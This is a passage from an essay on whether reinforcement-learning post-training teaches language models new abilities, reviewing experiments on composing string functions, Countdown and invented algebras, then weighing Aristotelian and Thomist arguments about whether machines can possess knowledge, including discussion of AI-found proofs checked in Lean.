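Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had general post-training, 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as by removing the vowels or sorting the characters. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16. In the first stage, they showed the model a function's definition and asked for the function's output on a given string. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on what remained. To predict those answers without the definitions, the model had to store each function's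 behaviour in its weights.

In the second stage, they gave the model combinations of two functions, with the definitions still hidden, and used RL to reward correct outputs. They trained it on combinations from one group of functions and tested it on combinations from another. The model had learned every function in the test but had never practised combining them.

One of their functions, g, deletes repeated neighbouring letters, and another, f, adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. If x is "tiheass", then g(x) is "tiheas" and the correct answer, f(g(x)), is "tiheassaehit". Applying f first gives "tiheassssaehit", and applying g to that gives the wrong answer, "tiheasaehit". So a solver can know both functions perfectly and still fail by leaving one out or applying them in the wrong order.

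Before RL, on problems that combined three functions, more than half of the model's answers ignored the combination, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After RL on two-function problems, none of its answers ignored the combination, 28% were correct, and most of the remaining mistakes came from getting a single function wrong.

After RL on two-function problems, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the training included neither. RL on single functions left both near zero. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts problems and then trains on its own correct answers. When they used this method on the same two-function problems, accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

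The results from repeated attempts address Yue and colleagues' argument most directly. On problems with one or two functions, the RL model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, just as it had in mathematics. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new ability because they used problems that the base model could already solve.

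The skill the model learned was also fairly general. Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned both the string functions and two-number Countdown scored 17% on three-number puzzles before RL and 35% after RL on string combinations alone. A model with the same RL but no Countdown training failed completely, so the skill of combining helped only where the model already had skills to combine.

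This is good evidence that RL taught the model a new ability, but the first stage of training complicates it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had presumably already been trained on a lot of code with one function inside another. In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues trained it on about 116,000 answers that each used a single function. That may partly explain why the model tended to deal with only one function, in which case RL restored some of an older ability.

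### Two studies from December 2025

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, separated recalling a fact from finding one in a text, two skills that people often use together. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of invented people. One question was about the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt named the editor, but the model had to recall who the partner was.

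A model trained directly on such combined questions got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar, but only 18% when it included a relation absent from the training questions. A model trained on the two skills separately began at 35% and 24%, and RL on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled its scores. This model still scored higher than it had before RL when allowed up to 512 attempts per question, whereas the gain from RL for the model trained on combined questions disappeared by 32 attempts.

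Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates a new strategy when a model has both atomic skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model already has. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. The model whose scores converged had already trained on the combined task, so RL may have had little left to add. Models that had learned only one of the two skills provide a cleaner comparison, and they did not generalise well after RL.

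Even the first half needs qualifying, because the separately trained model could already answer about a quarter of the hardest combined questions on one attempt, so it did not lack the combination altogether. As few as fifty combined examples improved it noticeably, whichever training method the researchers used. But RL did change where it went wrong. Its first mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way along the chain before RL, usually in reading the text, and about 70% of the way along afterwards, usually in recalling a fact.

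Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown to test whether RL could produce a solution pattern it had never rewarded. For example, 9/3 + 1 makes 4 from 9, 3 and 1, and has the pattern A/B + C. They removed every puzzle built on this pattern from the training set, including four-number versions such as A/B + C + D, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest.

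The model learned to solve the missing puzzles anyway. It first produced the three-number pattern and later the four-number ones. Before RL, it could write expressions with this pattern, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed one, even with 512 times the training budget. So RL mainly taught the model when to use the pattern. Someone who can recite a theorem but can't tell where it applies doesn't know much geometry, so learning when to use the pattern seems to be a real addition to the model's knowledge.

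Some patterns stayed hard for the trained model. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to write "A/" before it has worked out what goes in the brackets. The trained model's answers with this lopsided form of division were right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for divisions with two numbers on each side. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the need to plan ahead limits what RL can teach, which an overall score would not reveal.

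### More reliable steps or new moves

RL might also make long problems solvable without teaching a model anything about combining steps. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If RL raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). It would seem to have gained a new ability, although it had only become more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do.

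In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this view with four invented systems of algebra, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by RL on 12,800 problems with a single operation, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five. They looked at the test problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts before RL. After RL, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged 60%.

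The product of the step probabilities also predicted success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang, Li and colleagues call the result a new capability, but they explain it entirely by old ones getting stronger. In Aristotle's terms, the change could still be a kind of learning. If knowledge begins when the mistakes stop, as Burnyeat puts it, someone who gets each step right 30% of the time does not yet have the knowledge but might gain it through practice.

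However, Yuan and colleagues found that practice on single functions barely improved performance on combinations. The tasks may explain the difference. In the invented algebras, a longer problem repeats one operation, so a model that can continue the repetition needs little else. In the string task, the model had to parse a nested expression and apply different functions in the right order. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately through RL mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills helps much less with combined tasks.

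In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a result that more reliable steps cannot explain. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew everything in its training data. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". A model that follows the rules one at a time rewrites "bae" as "bc" and then as "a". After RL on longer problems, the model began to rewrite "bae" as "a" in one move. Its earlier training contained only single-rule moves, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

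The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens. On 32 of these, the model had no success in 1,024 attempts before RL, but afterwards it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked each move against the rules and found that most of the new shortcuts were valid. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. A solution can reach the right answer despite containing a bad move, and a model that copies the solution also copies the bad move. RL also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages moves that are common in failures.

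With a higher token limit, the original model might have solved some of the hard problems by its slower method. So the result shows that RL gave the model a new way of solving problems, but it is weaker evidence that those problems had been beyond it. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar change in Qwen3-4B, a much larger and more ordinary language model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits.

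### When no attempt succeeds

In all these experiments, the model solved some problems during RL, even if only easier ones. A model cannot learn through RL from a problem it always fails, so more training on that problem does not help unless something changes its attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by adding a little teaching, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They drew 256 answers to each training problem to find which problems a model could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to ten problems of each sort, chose a suitable range of difficulty for RL, and repeated the procedure twice.

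Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts on 538 test problems. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

These gains are evidence that post-training can give a model new abilities, although a teacher supplied part of what the models learned. It is also hard to say how much was new. Cai and colleagues measured the base model Qwen2.5-7B at 40% on AIME 2024 with 256 attempts, and at 52% after their training. Yue and colleagues had found that the same base model could solve 23 of the thirty problems, or 77%, with up to 1,024 attempts. So the base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems under other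 conditions.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where RL did not teach a model to combine skills. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with scrambled symbols for the numbers, then used RL on problems with three to five linked parts. RL helped a great deal if the earlier training had included some two-part problems. Without those problems, RL gave no improvement, although the model could do the separate parts.

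RL also did not give the model a method it lacked. One version had learned only to work forwards from the start of a problem, which is hard when the unknown is at the start. On such problems it scored 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after. Another version, trained on both forward and backward solutions, at first chose between the two methods more or less at random. RL taught it to pick the right one, and its overall score rose from 47% to nearly 96%.

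Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result on linked problems is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. One likely reason is that training started from different points. Yuan and colleagues began RL with only two functions, and their model could already solve about 5% of three-function problems. A model that starts on three to five linked parts may have no successes to learn from.

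### Two things to measure before RL

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that nobody can say whether RL creates abilities without first measuring what the model can do. Qu proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, and pass@k at a large k estimates it. Atomic skill coverage is how well the model carries out each step when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the correct intermediate result. If qⱼ is the success rate on step j, the coverage for a problem is

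c = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ),

because a single step that the model cannot do may be enough to block the solution.

When the model scores high on both the steps and whole solutions, Qu calls the case amplification and expects RL to make existing solutions more common. When the model can do the steps but rarely produces a whole solution, the case is composition-limited. When it also lacks steps, the case is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs more examples before RL can help. If the model produces whole solutions but seems to lack the steps, the researcher has probably broken the problem into the wrong steps or tested them badly.

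To test the idea, Qu trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134 and G then gives 12134. The test problems needed two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. The table shows the percentage solved on a single attempt, before and after the same RL procedure.

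| What the model had learned before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, and 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, and 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, and 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

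The middle row is the most important. All three models could do F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. RL then did not help two of them. A hundred combined examples were enough to change that, so those two models were close to having the ability, but RL alone could not produce it.

Gemma did improve without combined examples, so Qu checked its training records to find out why. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That success rate could be as low as about one in 20,000, but it gave RL enough to start from. This fits Qu's explanation, though Qu found the evidence only after seeing the result.

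The experiment is better evidence for full-solution support than for atomic skill coverage. The models that had learned F and seen 300 combined examples scored about zero when Qu tested G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions. So a model can have a step in one setting and appear to lack it in another. Qu accepts that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the steps works better than measuring whole solutions.

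### Knowing the parts and not the conclusion

Qu's cases correspond fairly well to Aristotle's stages. Amplification resembles possession, because the model can do every step and sometimes completes the solution, so RL mostly makes it use abilities it already has. The acquisition-limited case resembles first potentiality, because a model that has learned only F does not yet have G but can acquire it through training, as a child can acquire geometry.

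The composition-limited case falls between the sleeping geometer and the child. Aristotle discusses a similar case at the start of the *Posterior Analytics*, his work on scientific knowledge (71a17–b8). A man knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, but he has not yet recognised that a particular figure drawn in a semicircle is a triangle. The question is whether he knows that its angles add up to two right angles.

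Aristotle answers that the man knows it universally, because he knows it of every triangle, but does not know it without qualification, because he is not yet aware of this triangle. He learns the fact about its angles at the moment he recognises the figure as a triangle.

Aristotle wants to avoid the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* that people seem to learn either nothing or only what they already know. He rejects the reply that a person's knowledge covers only the triangles he has met, since a proof about triangles covers all of them. He answers instead that a person can in one sense already know what he is learning, as long as he does not already know it in the sense in which he is learning it.

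The same answer works quite well for a model that has learned f and g. It can apply each to strings it has never seen, so what it has learned is general, and f(g(x)) follows from it. In that sense the model already knew the answer before RL. But it could give the answer only after RL, and then even for functions it had never practised combining. If we ask only whether the ability was there before, we miss this difference.

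The comparison fails because the man and the models lacked different things. Aristotle's man lacks one fact, and he draws the conclusion as soon as he has it. Qu's models lacked no fact about F or G, yet two of them did not reach the conclusion even after 150 rounds of RL. A closer case is in the *Prior Analytics* (II 21), where someone knows that all mules are sterile and that this animal is a mule, yet believes that she is pregnant because he has not considered the two facts together. But even he needs only to think for a moment, while the models needed examples of how to combine what they had. That is more like learning a skill than waking up, and it is the best reason to say that post-training taught them something.

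### Very rare and never

A defender of the base model can reply that it already gave the solution a very low probability. Strictly speaking, this is always true, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero and so gives some to every text of finite length, including a correct solution to any problem that has one. But the same is true of a model with random weights. If that model gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular solution of 100 tokens with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A probability above zero therefore cannot be enough for a model to possess an ability.

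Experiments cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a very low one. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n. For the 128 failures that Wang, Li and colleagues required, the limit is 2.3%. Their example of five steps at 30% each has an overall success rate of about 0.24%, and a model with that rate would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. Many of the problems they classed as unsolvable may therefore have been solvable occasionally.

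The evidence from Abdulsalam and colleagues is stronger. They report no successes in 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 33,000 attempts in total, which puts the average success rate below roughly one in 11,000. But Gemma learned from successes that may have been rarer than that, so RL may still have found a few lucky attempts and built on them.

For this reason Qu defines support by what a model can reach with a practical number of attempts. This definition is sensible for predicting whether RL will work, but less useful for deciding whether a model has knowledge, since the answer would depend on how much computing time is available. What the model can do after training is better evidence of learning. The string model could combine functions that it had not practised together, and the symbol-rewriting model kept reusing its shortcuts on later problems. An increase in the frequency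 of a few lucky solutions would not explain either result.

### From small invented tasks to large models

Most of these experiments used models with between one and twelve billion weights, far fewer than the largest K2-Horizon model has, and many of the models had already been through some post-training. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* includes somewhat larger models. It used a programming language with 119 basic operations, in which the starting model could do nothing. In Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion weights, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the ability to combine operations came from supervised training on examples. This agrees with Qu and with Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and suggests that their results do not depend on the models being tiny.

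Some of the argument holds for models of any size, because even a large model needs a few successes for RL to reinforce. Size mostly changes which problems a model never solves. A large model has been trained on far more text in which people combine steps, so RL on school mathematics will probably amplify an ability it already has, which might not be true of a small model. The composition-limited cases would then be among much harder problems, on which researchers have run few controlled tests.

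Combining skills is also unusually straightforward in invented tasks, because f and g are clearly defined. A proof can be divided into steps in many ways, and choosing the steps is often most of the work. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. It tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had seen only separately, such as moving boxes and gravity, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

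There is good evidence that RL can teach new combinations of old steps, but only weak evidence that it can teach new steps. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could produce both without any examples, and they think random attempts would discover a complex step inefficiently. In Qu's experiment, models that had learned only F never solved a problem that also needed G, before or after RL.

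## The view that a machine cannot possess knowledge as a geometer does

People who disagree about what RL does to a base model usually agree that a language model could in principle know some geometry. Many philosophers who follow Aristotle, or Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built on Aristotle's work, reject this. They think a model is unlike the sleeping geometer, and unlike the child too, because the child has a human mind to learn with.

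### Two kinds of first actuality

Aristotle applies the term "first actuality" to both the soul and knowledge, and it is easy to confuse the two in arguments about machines. In *On the Soul* II 1 he defines the soul as the first actuality of a natural body that potentially has life. Here the first actuality is being alive, which for an animal includes having the powers to feed, perceive and move, whether or not it is using them. In II 5 his example is the knowledge of someone who has learned to read. She had a soul before she learned her letters and would still have it if she forgot them. Her soul makes her alive and able to learn, and her knowledge is a further state that she has acquired.

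Someone can think a model has reasoning ability as a first actuality without thinking that the model is alive. But the two uses of "first actuality" are connected, and the third view depends on the connection. Aristotle explains in II 5 that an untaught human is potentially a knower because his kind and his matter are of a certain sort. If only a thing with the right sort of soul can begin to learn, a thing without one lacks even first potentiality.

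In the chapter that defines the soul, Aristotle also says that if an axe were a natural body, being an axe would be its soul. An axe isn't a natural body, so it has no soul. But a few lines later he compares the soul to sight and to the power of a tool, and contrasts these with seeing and cutting. An axe on a shelf therefore has an unused power to cut, even though it isn't alive.

This passage limits what the third view can establish. A model without a soul could still have an ability that is not in use, and researchers could still ask whether pre-training or RL produced it. Defenders of the view have to show that such an ability would not be knowledge.

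### Nature, power, settled state and act

In the traditional argument, a thing's nature, or the kind of thing it is, gives it certain powers, such as the human power to understand. Teaching or practice can then bring a power into a settled state in which it works well and readily. Knowledge of geometry is such a state of the power to understand, and proving a theorem is an act that uses that knowledge. A stone can't know geometry, because it has no power of understanding to improve.

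Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, quotes the medieval maxim that a thing's way of acting follows from its way of being. He adds that settled states partly reverse this order, since people acquire them by repeatedly acting in the same way. Reinforcement learning looks similar, because a model's own repeated attempts change its weights. The case against machines therefore has to rest on the first two steps, nature and power.

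In *Physics* II 1 Aristotle says that natural things have within them a source of their own change and rest, and that artefacts, as artefacts, do not. He borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed, because the wood has a nature and the carpenter only imposed the shape of a bed on it.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie 2025) applies the distinction to AI. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but nothing in silicon is directed at answering questions. People impose that end through design, training and use. Chips are the material for a computing system, the system is the material for a trained model, and the model is the material for a commercial service, so people may impose different ends at different levels. Fourie wants to explain why AI systems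 might pursue goals such as acquiring resources, and does not discuss knowledge.

Tabaczek regards an AI system as a sophisticated aggregate of parts whose purposes come from its engineers. He regards a human being as a substance, Aristotle's word for a unified individual that exists in its own right, with a soul that gives her an intellect and purposes of her own. If he is right, training a model is a kind of making, like sculpting bronze, and has little in common with teaching a child. The dispute over RL would then be about which stage of that making gave the model its abilities.

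One objection is that a model's source of change may be partly inside it. No engineer specifies the final weights, and developers can use a model to write or grade its own training material. Aristotle has a reply in the same chapter, where he discusses a doctor who cures himself. The source of the recovery is within the doctor, but only because the same man happens to be both doctor and patient. Similarly, a model that helped to train itself would only happen to be both trainer and trainee, whereas a sapling grows because it is an oak. The reply is fair, though it becomes harder to maintain as models carry out more of their own training.

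A more serious objection is that the argument bases a conclusion about what a thing can do on where its ends came from. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, share much of Aristotle's metaphysics and hold that artefacts have real powers just as natural substances do. If so, being an artefact does not by itself rule out a power to reason. The geometer also got her geometry from outside, perhaps from a teacher her parents chose. A Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, will answer that she could take in the teaching only because she had the power to understand by nature. That may be true of her, but it doesn't show that nothing could have the same power except by nature.

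The claim about unity is harder to answer. An oak is clearly one thing, whereas a single file of weights can run on thousands of computers at once. If a model knows geometry, it is unclear whether the knower is the file, one running copy or the whole service. Anyone who credits a model with knowledge needs to explain this, but identifying who or what has the ability would not settle what the ability is.

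### Knowing why something must be true

The better arguments for the third view concern what is special about knowing. Aristotle says in the *Posterior Analytics* (I 2) that we know a thing without qualification when we know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. Someone who has memorised that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles does not know it in this sense until she sees why this must be true.

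In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) argues that language models fail on both counts. He uses "insight" to mean understanding why a statement is true. His main example is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" together with P. A beginner can learn to apply the rule before she has insight into it. She might gain that insight from a truth table, which lists the four ways P and Q can be true or false. In the only row where both premises are true, Q is also true.

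Menuge first argues that a model that finds this rule is right only by accident. If its developers had trained it on fallacies, the same method would have led it to infer P from "if P then Q" and Q. He compares the model to a broken clock, which gives the right time twice a day.

The comparison is weak because a model trained on good examples, unlike a broken clock, may be very reliable as it stands. The pupils of an incompetent teacher would learn false geometry by the same method that other pupils use to learn true geometry, but nobody concludes that the other pupils are right by accident. Menuge can reply that a good pupil might catch her teacher's mistake by working out the reasons for herself, and he adds that retraining would soon make a model abandon the rule. But then his objection is that the model does not grasp reasons, which does not depend on how it learned the rule.

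Menuge's more interesting argument is about necessity. A system that learns from examples can discover that a rule has worked so far, but past success does not show that the rule must always work. A logic student has also seen only a finite number of examples, but she can follow a proof by mathematical induction. The proof shows that if all the earlier lines of a derivation are true, the next line will be true too, however long the derivation is. Menuge concludes that she perceives a relation between universals, which are general things such as the form of a proposition. He thinks no physical system could interact with universals because they are not in space or time.

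This argument applies to brains as much as to computers. Menuge accepts this and concludes that human beings have an immaterial soul. Anyone who thinks that people do mathematics with their brains must already believe that a physical system can deal with necessary truths, and so has no reason to accept the argument about computers.

Aristotle himself was less suspicious of learning from examples, since he thought knowledge of principles begins with particular cases. At the end of the *Posterior Analytics* he says that repeated perceptions produce memory, that many memories produce experience, and that from experience the universal comes to rest in the soul. He calls this process induction and says the soul is the sort of thing that can undergo it. The disagreement is over whether a model could ever get from the cases to the principle.

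Tabaczek doubts that a machine could possess knowledge as a geometer does. In Aquinas's scheme, the settled state of knowledge lets a person draw correct conclusions from premises, but it depends on another state, called understanding, by which she grasps first principles directly. Tabaczek finds it hard to imagine an AI system with understanding in this sense. He allows that an AI system might have a virtue on a minimal definition, as a stable and reliable disposition that improves the use of some power. His example is a program for correcting text that begins to handle words outside its dictionary. He also considers whether AI could have genuine knowledge of conclusions, but decides against it because he thinks that reasoning requires a grasp of meaning. He proposes to call what such systems have "machine-based" knowledge.

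A model that can reliably prove theorems would fit that description well. Tabaczek also recognises that arguments from machines' poor performance soon go out of date, and he bases his case on what kind of thing a machine is. Better performance therefore does not refute him, but it does challenge Menuge, because some of his claims are about what machines can produce.

### What a computer-checked proof shows

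Menuge writes that language models "cannot justify universal necessary truths". In November 2026 an AI system did so by proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an important open problem. Aaronson explains the problem, which he posed with Andris Ambainis, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture was that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a substantial influence, however many variables there are. The new proof gives a bound of roughly 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d.

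The result matters for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the next, until the polynomial hardly varies, and then predict the quantum computer's answer. So on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

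*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence, reports that a research system the company built found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

This theorem holds for every degree and every number of variables, so no survey of examples could have established it. If justifying a necessary truth means producing a valid proof of it, a machine can justify one. The charge of being right by accident is also much weaker, because Lean would have rejected a faulty proof, although Lean provides this safeguard and the model does not. Menuge also thinks that machines only recombine what people have made. PSI says that its proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, but most human proofs build on earlier ideas too.

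The proof does not show that the system had insight. Lean verified every step, and nobody supposes that Lean understands quantum computing. The proof alone cannot confirm that the system had some sense of which ideas were promising, though this is natural to infer because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Aaronson says he does not know how much of the work was done by the model and how much by the surrounding research system. The model was also presumably far beyond the base-model stage, so the case is weak evidence about what a base model has.

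People, too, can accept a theorem without understanding it. Aaronson believed the proof was correct before he understood it, because Lean had checked it and experts had read it. In the *Posterior Analytics* (I 13), Aristotle distinguishes between knowing that something is so and knowing why. Aaronson knew that his conjecture was true, and the experts also knew why. Four of them, who had proved a special case a few months earlier, told PSI that "Everything is brought together in a rather magical way". So the proof contained reasons that people could learn from.

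*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) denies that the system that wrote the proof possessed those reasons. It describes AI-generated mathematical text as "essentially sterile" and holds that any contribution to mathematics comes from the mathematician who engages with it. But the text of Euclid's *Elements* doesn't understand geometry either, even though Euclid did, so the argument needs a reason to compare the process that wrote the proof to the book rather than to Euclid. The paper's reason is that simulating the processes of mathematics cannot do what reasoning does, even if the resulting text is indistinguishable from a mathematician's, but anyone who thinks the model reasoned will reject that premise.

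Other AI proofs offer more support for the sceptic's view. Later in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) similarly distinguishes establishing a result from understanding why it holds. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) suggests that this gap arises because training rewards any proof the checker accepts, whether or not anyone can read it.

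*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs on Euclid's *Elements* and finds that AI has a distinctive style. It cites earlier research in which AI proofs were wordy, dwelt on local details, and favoured procedure and algebra over geometric insight. This bears on whether a machine can have knowledge in Aristotle's sense, which requires a proof to start from premises that explain the conclusion. A proof can be valid without doing so. But many human proofs also fail to explain their conclusions, and the people who wrote them may understand the subject very well, so the style of a proof is only weak evidence of its author's insight.

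### Words and the things they are about

If producing reasons isn't enough for insight, Menuge and Tabaczek both think the missing element is meaning. Menuge appeals to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to match Chinese questions with suitable Chinese answers. People outside the room think he speaks Chinese, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

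Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers*, makes a more careful argument, and begins by building the best Thomist case for the opposite conclusion. Aquinas argued that people know universals, such as what it is to be a cat, as well as particular cats. He held that universals are immaterial, and concluded that the power that knows them is immaterial too. Some recent Thomists take predication, which means saying that a particular thing has some general feature, as the clearest sign of this power. Chatbots write sentences such as "the book is blue", so by this reasoning they would have immaterial intellects.

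One could object that a computer handles everything in a material medium. Lazzari points out that this doesn't defeat the argument, because human speech also depends heavily on the brain, and Thomists still infer an immaterial power from it. He answers instead that the argument leaves out a step. For Aquinas, the mind gets its universals by abstracting them from things it has perceived, whereas a chatbot trained only on text has encountered nothing else.

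He supports this with an example from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a model is trained on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The model could not pick out the picture of dogs jumping. Lazzari concludes that a chatbot's sentences only look like predication. By the same standard, he argues, a tourist who recites a memorised phrase is not really predicating in that language, and neither is a toddler who says "yes" because it tends to produce food.

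Lazzari limits his conclusion to the chatbots of his time, and part of it is now out of date. Developers now train many models on images together with text that describes them, so these models have sources outside language. He would still say that a statistical association between pictures and words falls short of abstraction, in which the mind grasps the whole of what a thing is, but the example of the jumping dogs no longer supports that claim.

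The demand for outside objects also fits some subjects better than others. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, a model learned functions that reverse or shorten strings of letters. These functions operate on the strings themselves, so the model was dealing with the objects and not only with words for them. Geometry is a harder case for the model. Aristotle says in *Physics* II 2 that geometers study the shapes of physical bodies, considered apart from their matter, and a model trained only on text has had no contact with physical bodies.

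Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reply to arguments of this kind by separating reasoning from understanding. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say it can be "purely behavioral". People often use methods they have picked up by imitation and do not fully grasp. By their definition, a model that imitates thinking step by step, corrects itself and reaches a new result has therefore reasoned. This argument has some merit, because simulating some processes, such as long division, involves actually carrying them out, which is not true of simulating a storm.

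Kempt and Lavie concede that the models lack understanding and that their reasoning is brittle, so they are closer to Tabaczek than their title suggests. What they call reasoning without understanding is very like his machine-based knowledge. They also think that a model trained only to predict text may be just a "stochastic parrot", Bender's phrase for a system that strings together likely words without regard to meaning. In their view, later training makes the difference. The results with opening cues are evidence against this, since two fixed tokens let some base models match their RL-trained versions on several tests.

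### Judgement that no rule can state

Groff and Symons argue instead from ethics, specifically from practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what one should do in a particular situation. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could match a person with good habits, because habits are regular and training captures regularities well. Such a machine would have the moral abilities of a nice teenager. But they deny that it could be wise, because the only rule for wisdom is to do what a wise person would do, and no programmer can turn that rule into instructions.

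One of their examples is a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to see a band he has always wanted to hear. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while a wise adult can weigh the promise against the concert. If developers trained a machine on examples of respect for persons and of fairness, it would need a way to decide which should count for more in a given case. A third set of examples might settle that, but the machine would then need a way to decide how much the third set should count.

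Groff and Symons's argument does not carry over easily to geometry. They contrast practical wisdom with the knowledge that grasps the forms of things and explains by means of them, and geometry belongs to the second kind. Each step of a proof follows rules, which is why Lean can check it. AI systems have now discovered many proofs, which weighs against extending the argument to discovery, even though no such rule determines what to try next.

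Groff and Symons also partly misdescribe machine learning. They write that a trained system can act only on a probability distribution over the items in its training set, or on rules. A language model's probabilities are for the next token, so it can write things that appear nowhere in its training data, and no one gives it a rule for weighing one consideration against another. If every ranking needed its own lessons, people would face the regress of training sets too. Groff and Symons could still be right that models tend towards conformity. They might add that a rational power, for Aristotle, involves desire and choice, which is a separate matter from whether a program can state that power.

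These writers agree much more in their doubts about machines than in their reasons. Menuge is sympathetic to the view that the soul is a substance of its own, united with the body, while the Thomists think of it as the form of a living human being. Lazzari claims only that the language of current chatbots is no evidence of an immaterial soul, and Groff and Symons don't appeal to immateriality at all. No single discovery would therefore answer all of them. A model that learned about dogs from cameras would weaken Lazzari's case, and one that judged hard moral cases well over many years would trouble Groff and Symons. Neither would affect Tabaczek's argument, which depends on what a machine is rather than what it does, so experiments can neither refute nor support it.

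### Knowledge and personhood

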